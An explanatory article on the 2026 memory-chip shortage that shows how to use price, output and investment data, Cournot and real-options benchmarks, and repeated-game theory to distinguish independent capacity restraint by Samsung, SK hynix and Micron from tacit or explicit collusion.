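# Capacity discipline or collusion in memory chips: how to read price and investment data

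## Memory chips, their makers, and four explanations for short supply

Memory chips hold the data and instructions that a processor works on. Almost every electronic device contains some, and three companies make most of them: Samsung Electronics and SK hynix of South Korea, and Micron Technology of the United States. They earn close to nine-tenths of global revenue from DRAM, the working memory of computers. Building data centres for artificial intelligence has pushed memory prices up several-fold, and some buyers have sued, alleging that the makers keep supply short on purpose.

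The industry uses the term "capacity discipline" to mean keeping supply growth at or below demand growth, whatever the reason. The term can describe the behavior of a prudent firm or of a cartel, a group of rivals who agree to limit output or fix prices. Telling the two apart requires data on prices, output and investment, and interpreting those data requires some knowledge of the product.

### Three kinds of memory

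DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second and loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash traps its charge in insulated cells and keeps its contents without power. It is slower than DRAM but much cheaper per bit, and phones, memory cards and solid-state drives use it for storage.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips that moves data at very high speed. It sits beside an AI accelerator, the processor (usually a graphics processor, or GPU) that does the calculations for training and running AI models. A "base die" at the bottom of the stack connects the DRAM layers to the GPU (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). Fortune (2026) attributed part of Micron's new standing to HBM. All other DRAM, including the DDR4 and DDR5 chips in PCs and servers, counts as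 conventional DRAM.

An AI accelerator needs memory because a large model consists of billions of learned numbers, far more than fit on the processor, which has to read them repeatedly as it works. The HBM stacks go into the same package as the processor, so manufacturers cannot finish or sell an accelerator if a stack is missing. The surrounding server needs conventional DRAM as well. Each central processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks comes with 1.5 terabytes of it, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). AI servers also need NAND drives to store earlier computations for reuse and to search large databases.

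*Memory Prices Soar* (2026), by the market-research firm TrendForce, estimates that DRAM and NAND will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, partly because of rising memory prices. A company that has already paid for buildings and processors will pay a great deal for the last few memory chips it needs to use them. A small shortfall can therefore raise prices a lot, and the makers profit from it whether or not they caused it.

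### How supply grows

Factories make memory chips by the hundred on discs of silicon called wafers, then test them and discard the failures. Output follows from three numbers:

bits produced = wafers started × bits per wafer × yield

Wafer starts, the number of wafers a factory begins processing in a month, are the usual measure of capacity. Bits per wafer rise when a maker moves to a new manufacturing generation, whose finer features store more data in the same area. Yield is the share of chips that work.

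Output depends on wafer starts, bits per wafer and yield together. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a factory starts 100,000 wafers a month, each with room for 16,000 gigabits, and 80% of the chips work. Monthly output is 1.28 billion gigabits. A new generation that fits 25% more bits on a wafer would raise output by 25% if yield held steady. But if yield falls to 70% while the engineers learn the process, output rises by only about 9%, and the rest of the gain comes later as yield recovers. Samsung accepted this kind of risk with HBM4, the newest type of HBM. 박 reported that it used a DRAM generation that was new to mass production, while its competitors began with an older one whose yields they already knew. An analyst who looks only at wafer starts will therefore miss most of the growth in a year when factories convert to a new generation. Looking only at bits can also mislead,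 because a yield problem may look like deliberate restraint.

Some ways of adding supply are faster than others. Yield can improve within months. Converting a production line takes longer and reduces output while the machines stand idle. Extra wafers need clean rooms (the dust-free halls where chips are made) and new equipment, and a whole new factory takes years. In TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*, analysts expected the three big makers to add bits in 2026 and 2027 mainly through newer generations. They expected wafer starts to grow only modestly, through tuning existing lines, buying clean rooms and taking space from other products. 凤凰网科技 reported that Counterpoint does not expect the main new factories to start production before 2028.

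Capital expenditure, the spending on buildings and equipment, sets output one to several years later. Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reported the company's March forecast of more than $25 billion in the fiscal year to August 2026, against the $22.4 billion analysts had expected, and an increase of over $10 billion the year after. Micron's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone exceeded that $25 billion, at $39.75 billion, by the TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The spending figure is consistent either with Micron investing as fast as builders and equipment suppliers allow or with it holding back.

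### Contract and spot prices

Large buyers such as phone makers and cloud companies negotiate a contract price with each supplier for a month or a quarter. The spot price is the price of immediate sales on the open market. The two prices do not always move together. In May 2026 contract prices were rising despite a sluggish spot market, according to TrendForce's *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report*. Spot prices are therefore a poor guide to what the makers earn.

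TrendForce noted that Samsung and Micron were the first to issue quotes for phone DRAM in the second quarter of 2026, while SK hynix and the Chinese maker CXMT had so far given only tentative prices. A supplier that quotes later may learn from customers what its rivals quoted, without speaking to them.

Long-term agreements also make prices harder to interpret. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* described them as increasingly common among large buyers, who now depend less on the spot market. By late 2026, price ceilings in these agreements covered nearly half of buyers' purchases by volume. Evertiq reported that TrendForce expected conventional DRAM contract prices to rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter, more slowly than before, partly because of the ceilings and partly because PC and phone makers had little room to absorb further increases. A flattening price series may therefore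 reflect terms agreed many months earlier, and is by itself little evidence of whether supply has loosened.

Average prices also need care because they can combine different kinds of memory. Counterpoint's average DRAM price for the third quarter, $1.90 per gigabit or about $15 per gigabyte, covers HBM, server, PC and phone memory. HBM is priced differently from the rest. In May 2026 its margins were lower than those on ordinary server modules, and TrendForce expected HBM prices to catch up later.

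### Who makes the chips

The latest shares of revenue look like this. A dash means that the source lists no share for the company.

| Maker | DRAM, Q3 2026 | HBM, Q2 2026 | NAND, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung (South Korea) | 37.8% | 33% | 28% |
| SK hynix (South Korea) | 28.7% | 50% | 18% |
| Micron (United States) | 20.6% | 18% | 14% |
| CXMT (China) | 9% | – | – |
| Nanya (Taiwan) | 2.2% | – | – |
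| Winbond (Taiwan) | 0.8% | – | – |
| PSMC (Taiwan) | 0.1% | – | – |
| Kioxia (Japan) | – | – | 15% |
| YMTC (China) | – | – | 13% |
| SanDisk (United States) | – | – | 11% |

The DRAM shares come from the TrendForce data in Evertiq, with the Taiwanese shares calculated from each firm's revenue. CXMT's share is a Counterpoint estimate from 박 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. The HBM column is from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) and adds up to 101 because of rounding. The NAND shares are calculated from the TrendForce revenue figures in 박 (2026), in *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점*, except YMTC's, which Choi (2026) estimates in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*.

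HBM is the most concentrated of the three markets, and its market shares have shifted the fastest. SK hynix's share fell from 64% in the second quarter of 2025 to 50% a year later, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%. Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, recounted that SK hynix had built its lead as a key supplier to Nvidia. The arrival of HBM4 gave Samsung an opening. Firms that compete hard over one product could still restrain supply of another together, so competition in HBM is little evidence of how they behave in conventional DRAM.

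The big three's share of the overall DRAM market has fallen a little. Fortune still put their share of production at about 95% in June 2026, but their share of revenue fell from 94% in the second quarter of 2025 (Counterpoint Research) to 87% in the third quarter of 2026 (TrendForce). Most of the lost share went to CXMT, whose revenue doubled in a single quarter, from $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion, according to the second-quarter figures in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

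CXMT and the Taiwanese makers form a competitive fringe, meaning smaller producers outside a suspected cartel. A fringe that can expand quickly makes restraint by the large firms pointless, because it takes the customers they turn away. Nanya, Winbond and PSMC do take some of those customers, but they supply older products and have only 3% of the market combined, so they cannot take many. The fringe is also not wholly independent of the leaders. TrendForce noted that PSMC's next expansion depends on a manufacturing licence from Micron. CXMT, though outside the suspected cartel, reported a gross margin of 89.5% for the third quarter. Any firm with memory to sell in a shortage can earn a margin like that, so high margins are not good evidence that a firm belongs to a cartel.

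NAND has more mid-sized makers. YMTC shipped 16% of all NAND bits but earned only 13% of the revenue, since it sells little to the server market, where prices are highest. Bits are the better measure of market share when the question is whether supply was restricted. Rankings can also mislead by leaving makers out. TrendForce's list of the top five NAND makers excludes YMTC because it covers only listed companies, according to IT之家's *TrendForce数据：五大上市NAND闪存制造商2026Q3相关营收环比增长25.2%* (2026).

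By Choi's figures, NAND revenue in the third quarter was about five times its level a year earlier, while bits shipped grew by 14%. The price per bit was therefore about 4.4 times as high. Almost all of the increase in revenue came from higher prices, which raises the question of why supply grew so little in response.

### Four explanations

There are four candidate answers, and they make different predictions.

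With a *physical limit*, firms want to produce more but cannot yet, because their clean rooms are full, equipment takes a long time to arrive, or a new process yields too few working chips. Factories should then be running at full load while their owners order equipment as fast as suppliers can deliver it. The historically low inventories that TrendForce reported in 2026 fit this explanation, but they also fit firms deliberately holding back supply. Lack of money is probably not the obstacle, since TechInsights expected the big three to generate roughly $300 billion of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026.

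*Independent restraint* means that each firm holds back because doing so is more profitable, even if rivals do not respond. A new DRAM factory costs tens of billions of dollars and may open during a slump. A large maker that sells more bits also lowers the price of all the bits it already sells. The non-cooperative benchmark is the output, price and investment we would expect if each firm maximised its own profit, taking rivals' choices as given. If restraint is independent, actual investment should be close to that benchmark.

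Under *tacit coordination*, firms exchange no promises, but each limits its expansion because it expects rivals to do the same and fears that they will expand if it does not. Courts call this conscious parallelism. Investment should then stay below the benchmark, and when one firm expands or cuts prices, the others should respond with expansions or price cuts of their own.

An *agreement* exists when rivals commit to one another to restrict supply or fix prices. Output and prices may look the same as under tacit coordination, but an agreement should also involve contact between rivals, such as meetings, calls or exchanged price lists, before they act.

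Firms restrain supply deliberately in three of the four cases, but only an agreement between them is illegal. Much of the public argument confuses deliberate restraint with illegal agreement. For example, IT之家 relayed TrendForce's view that makers had limited willingness to expand NAND output in late 2026, which sounds like a decision. 박, reporting the same research, wrote that makers were moving capacity to DRAM and HBM, which left less room for NAND. Both descriptions can be true, and neither implies that one maker consulted another.

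The dispute over DRAM is similar. Seventeen American plaintiffs sued the big three in June 2026, alleging that the companies used the shift to HBM as a pretext for cutting ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S. Class-Action Lawsuit* (2026) describes this allegation and the opposing argument that AI demand caused the shortage. The makers have said publicly that they are redirecting capacity to HBM, and the disagreement is over their claim that each acts independently.

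Different explanations can also apply at different dates. A shortage of clean rooms may physically limit output in 2026, but only because makers decided some years earlier not to build more. They may have been sensibly cautious after a slump, or they may have expected that rivals would not build either. If factories are full today, makers are not restricting output today, but it remains unclear why they did not build more factories earlier.

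### The legal rule

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and a plaintiff must show an actual agreement. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing* reports that the federal appeals court for the western states applied this requirement in 2022, when it upheld the dismissal of an earlier DRAM case because the makers' conduct was "more likely explained by lawful, unchoreographed free-market behavior". Plaintiffs without direct proof of an agreement rely on plus factors, which are facts beyond similar conduct that make a court more willing to infer one. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. In a concerted practice,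 rivals stop short of an agreement but knowingly substitute cooperation for the risks of competition, and exchanging pricing plans can be enough. The European rule therefore covers somewhat more conduct, but under both laws a firm may watch its rivals and adapt to what they do.

### The order of the questions

Someone who starts from market data, with no inside documents, should take the questions in this order:

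1. Could the firms have produced more? This calls for evidence on factory loads, inventories and equipment delivery times, both for the months of the shortage and for the earlier date when new factories would have had to be ordered.
2. If they could, did they supply less than each would have chosen alone? Only a non-cooperative benchmark can answer this, and a low level of investment proves nothing without one.
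3. If they fell short of the benchmark, did each firm's moves depend on what the others did? Here the timing of expansions, cuts and price changes matters more than their size.
4. If so, did the rivals communicate or commit to one another? Prices and output can suggest where to look, but the answer has to come from messages, meetings and witnesses.

A recorded phone call in which chipmakers agreed to fix prices would let an investigator go straight to the fourth question, because such an agreement is illegal even if the factories were full and it had no effect.

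## Estimating how much capacity a memory maker would build on its own

A memory maker that builds little during a shortage may be acting in its own interest without colluding with rivals. To check, an analyst needs a non-cooperative benchmark, which is an estimate of how much the company would invest on its own. The estimate has to account for the cost of a factory, the time it takes to build, how buyers respond to price, and how uncertain demand looked when the company made its decision.

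### Factory costs and construction times

Four SK hynix projects give a good idea of the scale.

| Factory | Approved | First clean room | Announced cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju (DRAM) | April 2024 | October 2025 | over 20 trillion won, with equipment |
| Yongin 1 (DRAM) | July 2024 | February 2027 (planned) | 31 trillion won, without equipment |
| Yongin 2 (DRAM) | August 2026 | June 2029 (planned) | 35.2 trillion won |
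| M17, Cheongju (NAND) | August 2026 | 2028 (planned) | 19.1 trillion won |

The costs of the two newest projects come from Song (2026). SK hynix converted the 31 trillion won for the first Yongin factory to about $21.5 billion. This covers two building shells and six clean rooms, but not installing any machines.

SK hynix announced in 2024 that it would spend a total of more than 20 trillion won on M15X. According to the copy of the announcement on TechPowerUp, 5.3 trillion of that was for the building, so roughly three-quarters was for equipment. At the same ratio, the first Yongin factory would cost about $80 billion once fully equipped. This is only a rough guide, because M15X is an extension and Yongin is a new site.

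M15X took about 18 months from approval to its first clean room. The Yongin factories need 31 and 34 months. A new clean room also needs machines, which come from a few manufacturers in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. In busy periods they can take over a year to arrive, according to SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share sale. M15X began processing wafers a few months after its clean room opened, and the company expected output to rise gradually. Spending on the other clean rooms in the first Yongin factory runs to the end of 2030, more than six years after the first approval. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a new site takes about three years to produce its first chips and five or more to reach full output.

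Micron (2026) blamed the delays on slow construction, permits and a shortage of skilled tradespeople, and expected industry supply to improve only gradually in 2028. A maker accused of holding back capacity has a motive to give this explanation, but SK hynix's construction dates support it.

A memory maker can change its construction plans much faster than it can build. Evertiq (2026) reported that SK hynix originally planned to finish its four Yongin factories by 2045 and now aims for 2033. Faster construction alone cannot explain a 12-year difference, so the old date probably reflected how much memory the company expected to sell at a profit.

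### Why makers cut investment before output

Once a factory exists, its owner has already spent most of the money, whether or not the machines run. At SK hynix, depreciation and amortisation, the accounting charges that spread past spending over later years, came to 13.9 trillion won in 2025. That was 28% of its operating costs and more than the 12.1 trillion won it spent on raw materials, supplies and consumables. The share of costs it cannot avoid in a slump is larger. The company warns in its prospectus that it has little room to cut research or factory spending in a downturn without losing ground to competitors.

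SK hynix lost 9.1 trillion won in the slump of 2023, but its operations earned 5.9 trillion before depreciation and amortisation, so sales more than covered running costs. Closing the factories would have given up that money and recovered none of the cost of building them. The company kept selling, and its quarterly figures imply that it shipped about 30% more DRAM bits at the end of 2023 than a year earlier, though some of those may have come from inventory. Its capital expenditure was 8.3 trillion won that year, well below the 13.6 trillion of depreciation and amortisation, but rose to 15.9 trillion in 2024 and 27.5 trillion in 2025.

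A small producer keeps its factory running as long as the price covers running costs. It builds another only if it expects the price to also cover the cost of the factory and a normal return on the money invested. If it expects prices to stay between those two levels, it keeps its existing factory running but doesn't build a new one. Cuts in investment are therefore more common than cuts in output, and a cut in investment after a slump is weak evidence of any cause other than the slump.

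A large maker has a reason to cut output sooner than a small one, because the cut raises the price of everything it still sells. Suppose three firms each sell 20 units at a price of 10. If one cuts to 16 units and the price rises to 14, its revenue rises from 200 to 224 while its running costs fall. The cut is profitable even if the other two firms do nothing, so it does not prove coordination.

### Learning by doing

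Makers also keep producing because they learn to make chips more cheaply as they gain experience. When a DRAM generation is new, as many as 90% of the chips may fail, but the failure rate can drop below 10% with experience.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated the effect from quarterly shipments of seven DRAM generations between 1974 and 1992. Unit cost fell by about 20% on average each time cumulative output doubled, with estimates for different generations ranging from 10% to 27%. In a formula:

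unit cost = initial cost × (cumulative output ÷ initial output)^−0.32

A chip that costs $10 after the first million units would cost $8 after two million, $6.40 after four million and $5.12 after eight million.

Firms learned about three times as much from making an extra chip themselves as from an extra chip made by a rival, so most of the reward for extra output goes to the firm that produces it. If making a $10 chip today saves the firm $2 on later chips, the chip's effective cost is $8. A firm acting alone may therefore sell a new generation of chips below their current production cost for a while.

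This matters most for new products. Asmat (2016) explains in *Collusion Along the Learning Curve* that engineers have already found most of the savings in an old generation. A maker therefore gives up little learning when it cuts production of an old product such as DDR4, and much more when it cuts production of its newest one. The gains from a new generation can also come quickly. Micron said in its *MU Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that its latest DRAM generation had reached mature yields 50% faster than the one before.

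Irwin and Klenow's 20% figure depends on the assumption that the firms competed independently, which they used to infer costs from prices and market shares because they had no cost data. The figure therefore cannot be used to show that the firms did compete. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of quarterly DRAM data, found smaller learning effects and more competitive behaviour after accounting for each firm making several products. Production volume may not be the only cause of the savings. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* traced them to deliberate work on yields, and found that firms lose some of the knowledge when they move a process away from where they developed it.

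### Three firms choosing output independently

In 1838, the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published what is now the standard model of a market with a few large producers. Each firm chooses its output, taking the others' output as given, and the price settles where buyers will take the total. The model suits memory fairly well, since the chips are similar and makers commit to capacity long before they know the price.

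Suppose that price = 100 − total output, and that the full cost of a unit is 20. If a firm makes q units and its rivals together make R, its profit is

(100 − R − q − 20) × q = (80 − R − q) × q

which is highest when q = (80 − R) ÷ 2. With three identical firms, R is 2q, so each firm makes 20 units. Total output is 60 and the price is 40. None of the three can do better alone. At 20 units a firm earns 400, and if it moved to either 15 or 25 it would earn 375.

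| How the firms behave | Total output | Price | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Three independent firms | 60 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Perfect cartel | 40 | 60 | 1,600 |

Three firms can therefore charge twice the full cost without any coordination. An analyst who compared their output with the competitive level of 80 would mistake ordinary behaviour in a concentrated market for collusion. Only output below 60 needs a further explanation. A cartel would find it hard to hold output at 40 because each member could earn more by secretly producing extra. Learning by doing raises the output benchmark slightly. If each unit made today reduces later costs by 4, the firms act as if the cost were 16, so total output rises to 63 and the price falls to 37.

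Prices in 2026 were much higher than anything in the table. Micron's gross margin reached 87% in the quarter that ended in early September, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), so its revenue was nearly eight times the cost of the goods it sold. Irwin and Klenow point out that the Cournot pricing formula fails when firms run out of capacity, and a small change to the example shows why. If demand jumps so that price = 200 − output, while the three firms' factories can still make only 60, the price goes to 140, or seven times cost. If the industry had been perfectly competitive and had built capacity for 80, the price would still go to 120.

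Full factories would not show whether the firms were colluding either. At the new level of demand, a cartel would want to sell 90, so if it had capacity for only 60, it would use all of it. Its price and factory utilization would be the same as those of independent firms with the same capacity.

If the higher demand lasts, three independent firms will more than double their capacity, expanding until output reaches 135 and the price has fallen to 65. A cartel will add half to its capacity and stop at an output of 90, with the price at 110. During a boom, investment is therefore a much better sign of restraint than price.

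### The value of waiting

Those targets assume that everyone knows the higher demand will last. Makers have to commit to new factories before they know that, and past booms have ended in gluts and heavy losses. A firm that waits can avoid building one if the demand doesn't last.

Suppose a factory costs $20 billion, whether the firm builds it this year or next. In a year, the firm will know whether the factory's future profits are worth $36 billion or $12 billion, with equal odds. The firm discounts future money by 10% a year.

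- If it builds now, it gets something worth $24 billion on average in a year, or $21.8 billion today. After the $20 billion cost, the project is worth $1.8 billion.
- If it waits, it builds only in the good case and gains $16 billion. Half of that is $8 billion, which is worth $7.3 billion today.

Building now is profitable, but waiting is worth $5.5 billion more. About $3.6 billion of the difference comes from avoiding the bad case, and about $1.8 billion from paying for the factory a year later. An outsider who saw only that the firm had turned down a profitable factory might wrongly suspect collusion.

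So far the example leaves out the sales that the firm loses by waiting. If building now earned the firm an extra $6 billion by the end of the first year, that profit would be worth $5.5 billion today, and building now and waiting would be equally good. If the extra profit were more than $6 billion, building now would be better. If construction takes three years, the extra profit arrives three years later and has to be about $8 billion to be worth the same today.

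How much the firm has to sell to earn $6 billion depends on its margin. SK hynix kept 18% of its revenue after running costs in 2023. At that rate, it would need $33 billion of sales, far more than a $20 billion factory could plausibly bring in during a slump. In the first quarter of 2026 the company kept about 79%, so $7.6 billion of sales would be enough. Waiting was easy to justify in 2023 and much harder in 2026. A firm could still justify it in 2026 because a factory approved that year wouldn't sell chips until about 2029, and nobody knows what memory will cost then.

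Long-term contracts reduce the risk. Micron has signed 26 "take-or-pay" agreements, under which customers must pay for the memory whether or not they still want it. 鲍 (2026), in *美光电话会*, put Micron's remaining orders at about $150 billion and reported that some of the agreements run to 2031. Suppose such contracts raised the factory's value in the bad case from $12 billion to $20 billion. Building now would then be worth $5.5 billion. Waiting would still be worth $7.3 billion, but an extra $2 billion of first-year profit would be enough to close the gap.

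Micron's spending rose as the contracts came in. The March forecast reported by Bloomberg implied a little over $35 billion for the fiscal year to August 2027. By the end of September, the company planned to spend about $25 billion in the first half and more in the second. Most of the increase was for construction. Its finance chief attributed the increase to the long lead times of new factories and to the contracts, which made demand easier to foresee. A firm acting independently should respond this way, but the increase does not show that Micron is spending as much as the benchmark requires.

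A maker can also put up the building early and order the machines once demand is clearer. At M15X the building accounted for only about a quarter of the planned spending. This approach shortens the delay in a boom and limits the loss in a slump, but it also means an announced total is not a commitment. SK hynix warns investors that it may delay or abandon parts of its announced plans if the market changes.

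### If a rival builds first

Waiting to invest is less attractive if a rival can take the opportunity first. *Option Exercise Games* (Steven Grenadier, 2002) models several firms deciding when to expand while demand moves unpredictably. The more firms there are, the less each gains by waiting, and with many competitors they invest almost as soon as the expected return covers the cost.

In the factory example, suppose that building now would keep a rival out, but that if the firm waits, the rival builds first and makes a later factory less valuable. Waiting is still worth more than building now unless the later factory's value in the good case drops from $36 billion to $24 billion or less.

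A drop of that size is not very likely in memory. A factory that opens a year late sells the same kind of chip at the same market price as the one that opened first, and demand may be large enough for both. Song reported a projection that demand for DRAM and NAND will grow by 19% a year until 2030, which would double the market in four years. With only three big makers, waiting would also keep some of its value in Grenadier's model. Firms in that model expand in very small steps, whereas a memory factory is one large project. Each firm in the model also treats the others' plans as fixed, so none builds early to discourage the rest.

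Building early may not deter rivals in practice either. If a rival will build regardless, its extra supply makes the bad case worse, which is a reason to wait.

Even so, the objection exposes a weakness in the defence of caution, because a firm loses less by waiting if its rivals also wait. Calculating the value of a single firm's option cannot show whether restraint is independent or tacitly coordinated, since the rivals' plans are an assumption in the calculation.

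### From the example to an estimate

An analyst forecasts demand, works out how many bits three independent firms would supply, and converts those bits into wafers. If demand grows by the projected 19% a year and new chip generations add 10% a year to the bits on each wafer (an invented figure), wafer starts have to grow by about 8% a year to keep prices steady. Given the construction times at Yongin, the firms would have to approve the factories for those extra wafers about three years ahead.

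The forecast must be one the firms could have made at the time. Supply in 2026 depends largely on decisions from 2023 and 2024, when SK hynix was coming out of a period of falling prices and heavy losses. If the analyst uses 2026 prices in the benchmark, almost any decision from 2023 looks like deliberate restraint.

Economists have built fuller models than the one-period Cournot model. Siebert and Zulehner, for example, modelled DRAM makers that look ahead over the whole life of a chip generation when they decide whether to enter, how much to produce and when to leave. The firms in their model differ in productivity and take learning by doing into account. Such a model is more realistic, but it still needs an estimate of how buyers respond to price.

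### How the benchmark goes wrong

That response is the elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in purchases when the price rises by 1%. For independent firms, the Cournot model gives

price = full cost ÷ (1 − market share ÷ elasticity)

In the example with three firms, the elasticity at a price of 40 is only about 0.67, so the price is twice the cost. The published estimates that Irwin and Klenow collected, which cover chips from the early 1970s to the late 1980s, lie between 1.5 and 2.3. They used 1.8 themselves. Such figures give very different prices, shown here as multiples of full cost for three equal firms:

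| Elasticity | Independent firms | Perfect cartel |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.29 | 3.00 |
| 1.8 | 1.23 | 2.25 |
| 2.3 | 1.17 | 1.77 |

At an elasticity of 1.8, a lasting price of twice full cost would be much closer to the cartel's price than to the independent one. Independent behaviour could therefore explain such a price only if buyers respond little to price. Cloud companies with half-finished data centres probably respond little for a few months, but over the years it takes to build a memory factory, they can redesign their systems to use less memory or cancel projects. An investment benchmark should use this longer-run response. An analyst who uses the short-run figure will underestimate how much independent firms would build and may overlook real restraint.

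Subsidies raise the amount a firm would build on its own. Micron received a payment under the US CHIPS Act in 2025 after reaching a construction milestone at its new Idaho factory. In South Korea, tax credits for capital expenditure were the main reason SK hynix's effective tax rate fell from 17.1% in 2024 to 14.9% in 2025. In the factory example, a $5 billion grant available only this year makes building now worth $6.8 billion, nearly as much as waiting. If the analyst leaves out the grant, a firm that is holding back may appear to invest a normal amount.

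State-backed rivals cause the opposite error, because a government may keep a producer going for reasons other than profit. Asmat recounts how state-owned banks rescued Hynix (now SK hynix) in the early 2000s. The present concern is CXMT. Its investors include Chinese state funds, and SK hynix's prospectus lists it as a major DRAM competitor.

Suppose a state-backed producer joins the three firms in the original example and makes 20 units whatever the price. Each of the three then does best by making 15 units instead of 20. Together they make 45, and the price is 35. An analyst who ignored the fourth producer would expect 60 units from the three firms, find 45, and conclude that they were behaving almost like a cartel.

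## When rivals hold back together without an agreement

The three independent firms in the Cournot example earn 400 each but could earn 533 each by cutting their total output from 60 to 40. If they competed only once, each would gain by producing more than its share of the 40. Memory makers face the same rivals every quarter, so each can decide how much to hold back after seeing what the others did.

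### Why cheating may not pay

Suppose each firm makes 13.3 units, a third of the cartel's output, and keeps doing so as long as the others do. Economists call it cheating if one firm makes more, even when there is no agreement to break. The most profitable way to cheat is to make 26.7 units, which lowers the price from 60 to 46.7 and earns the firm 711 for one period instead of 533. The others then stop holding back, and all three earn 400 in each later period. Cheating therefore raises the firm's profit by 178 once and lowers it by 133 in every later period.

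The choice depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Holding back pays if

δ ≥ (711 − 533) ÷ (711 − 400) = 0.571

If the rivals take two periods to respond, the cheating firm earns 711 twice. Then δ² must be at least 0.571, so δ must be at least 0.756.

This works without promises between the firms. The threat is credible because, once all three are back at 20 units, none of them can do better by departing from that level alone.

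With n equal firms, the lowest discount factor that lets them hold back together is (n + 1)² ÷ [(n + 1)² + 4n]. DRAM has gone from about eleven substantial makers to three, which lowers this minimum from 0.766 to 0.571. A firm that discounts future money by 10% a year values profit a quarter from now at 0.976 of today's, well above both minimums, so even eleven makers could hold back together if they noticed cheating within a quarter.

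Rivals in real industries seem to hold back less often than this suggests. In US manufacturing data, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* found that margins in concentrated industries with uniform products were closer to the Cournot level than the monopoly level. One likely reason is that the condition shows only that restraint could last, not how it starts. Firms could sustain a total output of 45 or 50 as well as 40, and they somehow have to settle on the same figure.

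### How well memory fits the theory

Memory makers can watch each other's factories quite easily. They announce new sites years ahead, tell investors how much they plan to spend, and can read quarterly estimates of market shares. A rival can't hide a clean room the way it can hide a better yield or a discount to one customer. Joint restraint is therefore easier to police in factory building than in pricing.

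Rivals can deter a cheat even though factories take years to build. In the three-firm example, restraint holds if a dollar received when the rivals respond is worth at least 57 cents today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that allows a delay of almost six years. A new site takes about three years to produce its first chips, so the rivals could start building only when the cheat's chips reached the market and still deter it. In practice, they would see the construction site and could start much sooner. However, the cheat's factory is permanent and leaves less room in the market, so the rivals may build less in response than they otherwise would have, making the punishment milder.

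*The Dynamics of Industry Investments* models two firms that add capacity in large, durable units. At first they race to invest, so one builds the first factory earlier than is socially optimal. Once both have capacity, they may tacitly collude by postponing the next investment. This collusion is easier to sustain when demand is volatile, the market is growing fast and interest rates are low. The memory market has usually had volatile demand and fast growth.

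Learning by doing makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose each unit made today also saves the firm 4 on later chips. If outputs stay as they were in the example, the gain from cheating rises from 178 to 231 because the cheat learns from its extra units. The later loss falls from 133 to 107 per period because all three firms learn more once they stop holding back. The required discount factor therefore rises from 0.571 to 0.684. Restraint should be weaker in new chip generations than in old ones, as it was in the DRAM cartel of 1998–2002.

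### Price wars, booms and slumps

Memory demand rises and falls sharply, and economists disagree about when in the cycle restraint should break down.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that see the market price but not their rivals' output or the exact state of demand. The firms choose a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to Cournot output for a fixed time before holding back again. Weak demand alone can set off such a price war. The firms know that nobody has cheated, but they go through with the war because each would be tempted to overproduce if low prices had no consequences. A collapse in prices is therefore poor evidence that firms were not colluding before it.

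Memory fits this model only partly. Its products are similar, as the model requires, but the model also assumes a stable industry, and memory changes quickly. Published market shares also help makers tell weak demand from a rival's extra output, so they have less need for price wars. Green and Porter thought it natural to assume that such a complicated arrangement came from an explicit agreement, though they accepted that it could arise tacitly. Farrell, in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and “Coordinated Effects”*, similarly argued that firms need careful coordination to use trigger strategies on purpose, but not to respond to rivals in other ways. Price wars that began at the same price each time and lasted a fixed period would therefore be some evidence of an agreement.

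In two other theories, firms can see the state of demand. The three-firm example shows how these theories differ. Suppose δ is 0.8 and demand is normally price = 100 − output, but rises to price = 180 − output in a boom and falls to price = 60 − output in a slump.

| Demand now | Demand expected later | Gain from cheating | Later losses, valued today | Can full restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
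| Normal | Normal | 178 | 533 | Yes |
| Boom | Normal | 711 | 533 | No |
| Boom | Boom | 711 | 2,133 | Yes |
| Normal | Slump | 178 | 133 | No |

Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, studied booms that give no information about future demand. Cheating is most tempting at the peak, because there is more business to take, while the later punishment is no worse than usual. The firms avoid a breakdown by restricting output less. In the example, they would raise total output in the boom from the cartel's 80 to about 85, lowering the price from 100 to about 95. If firms set prices and have constant unit costs, the collusive price can even fall as the boom gets stronger. Rotemberg and Saloner pointed to price wars among American railways in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, both at times of high demand.

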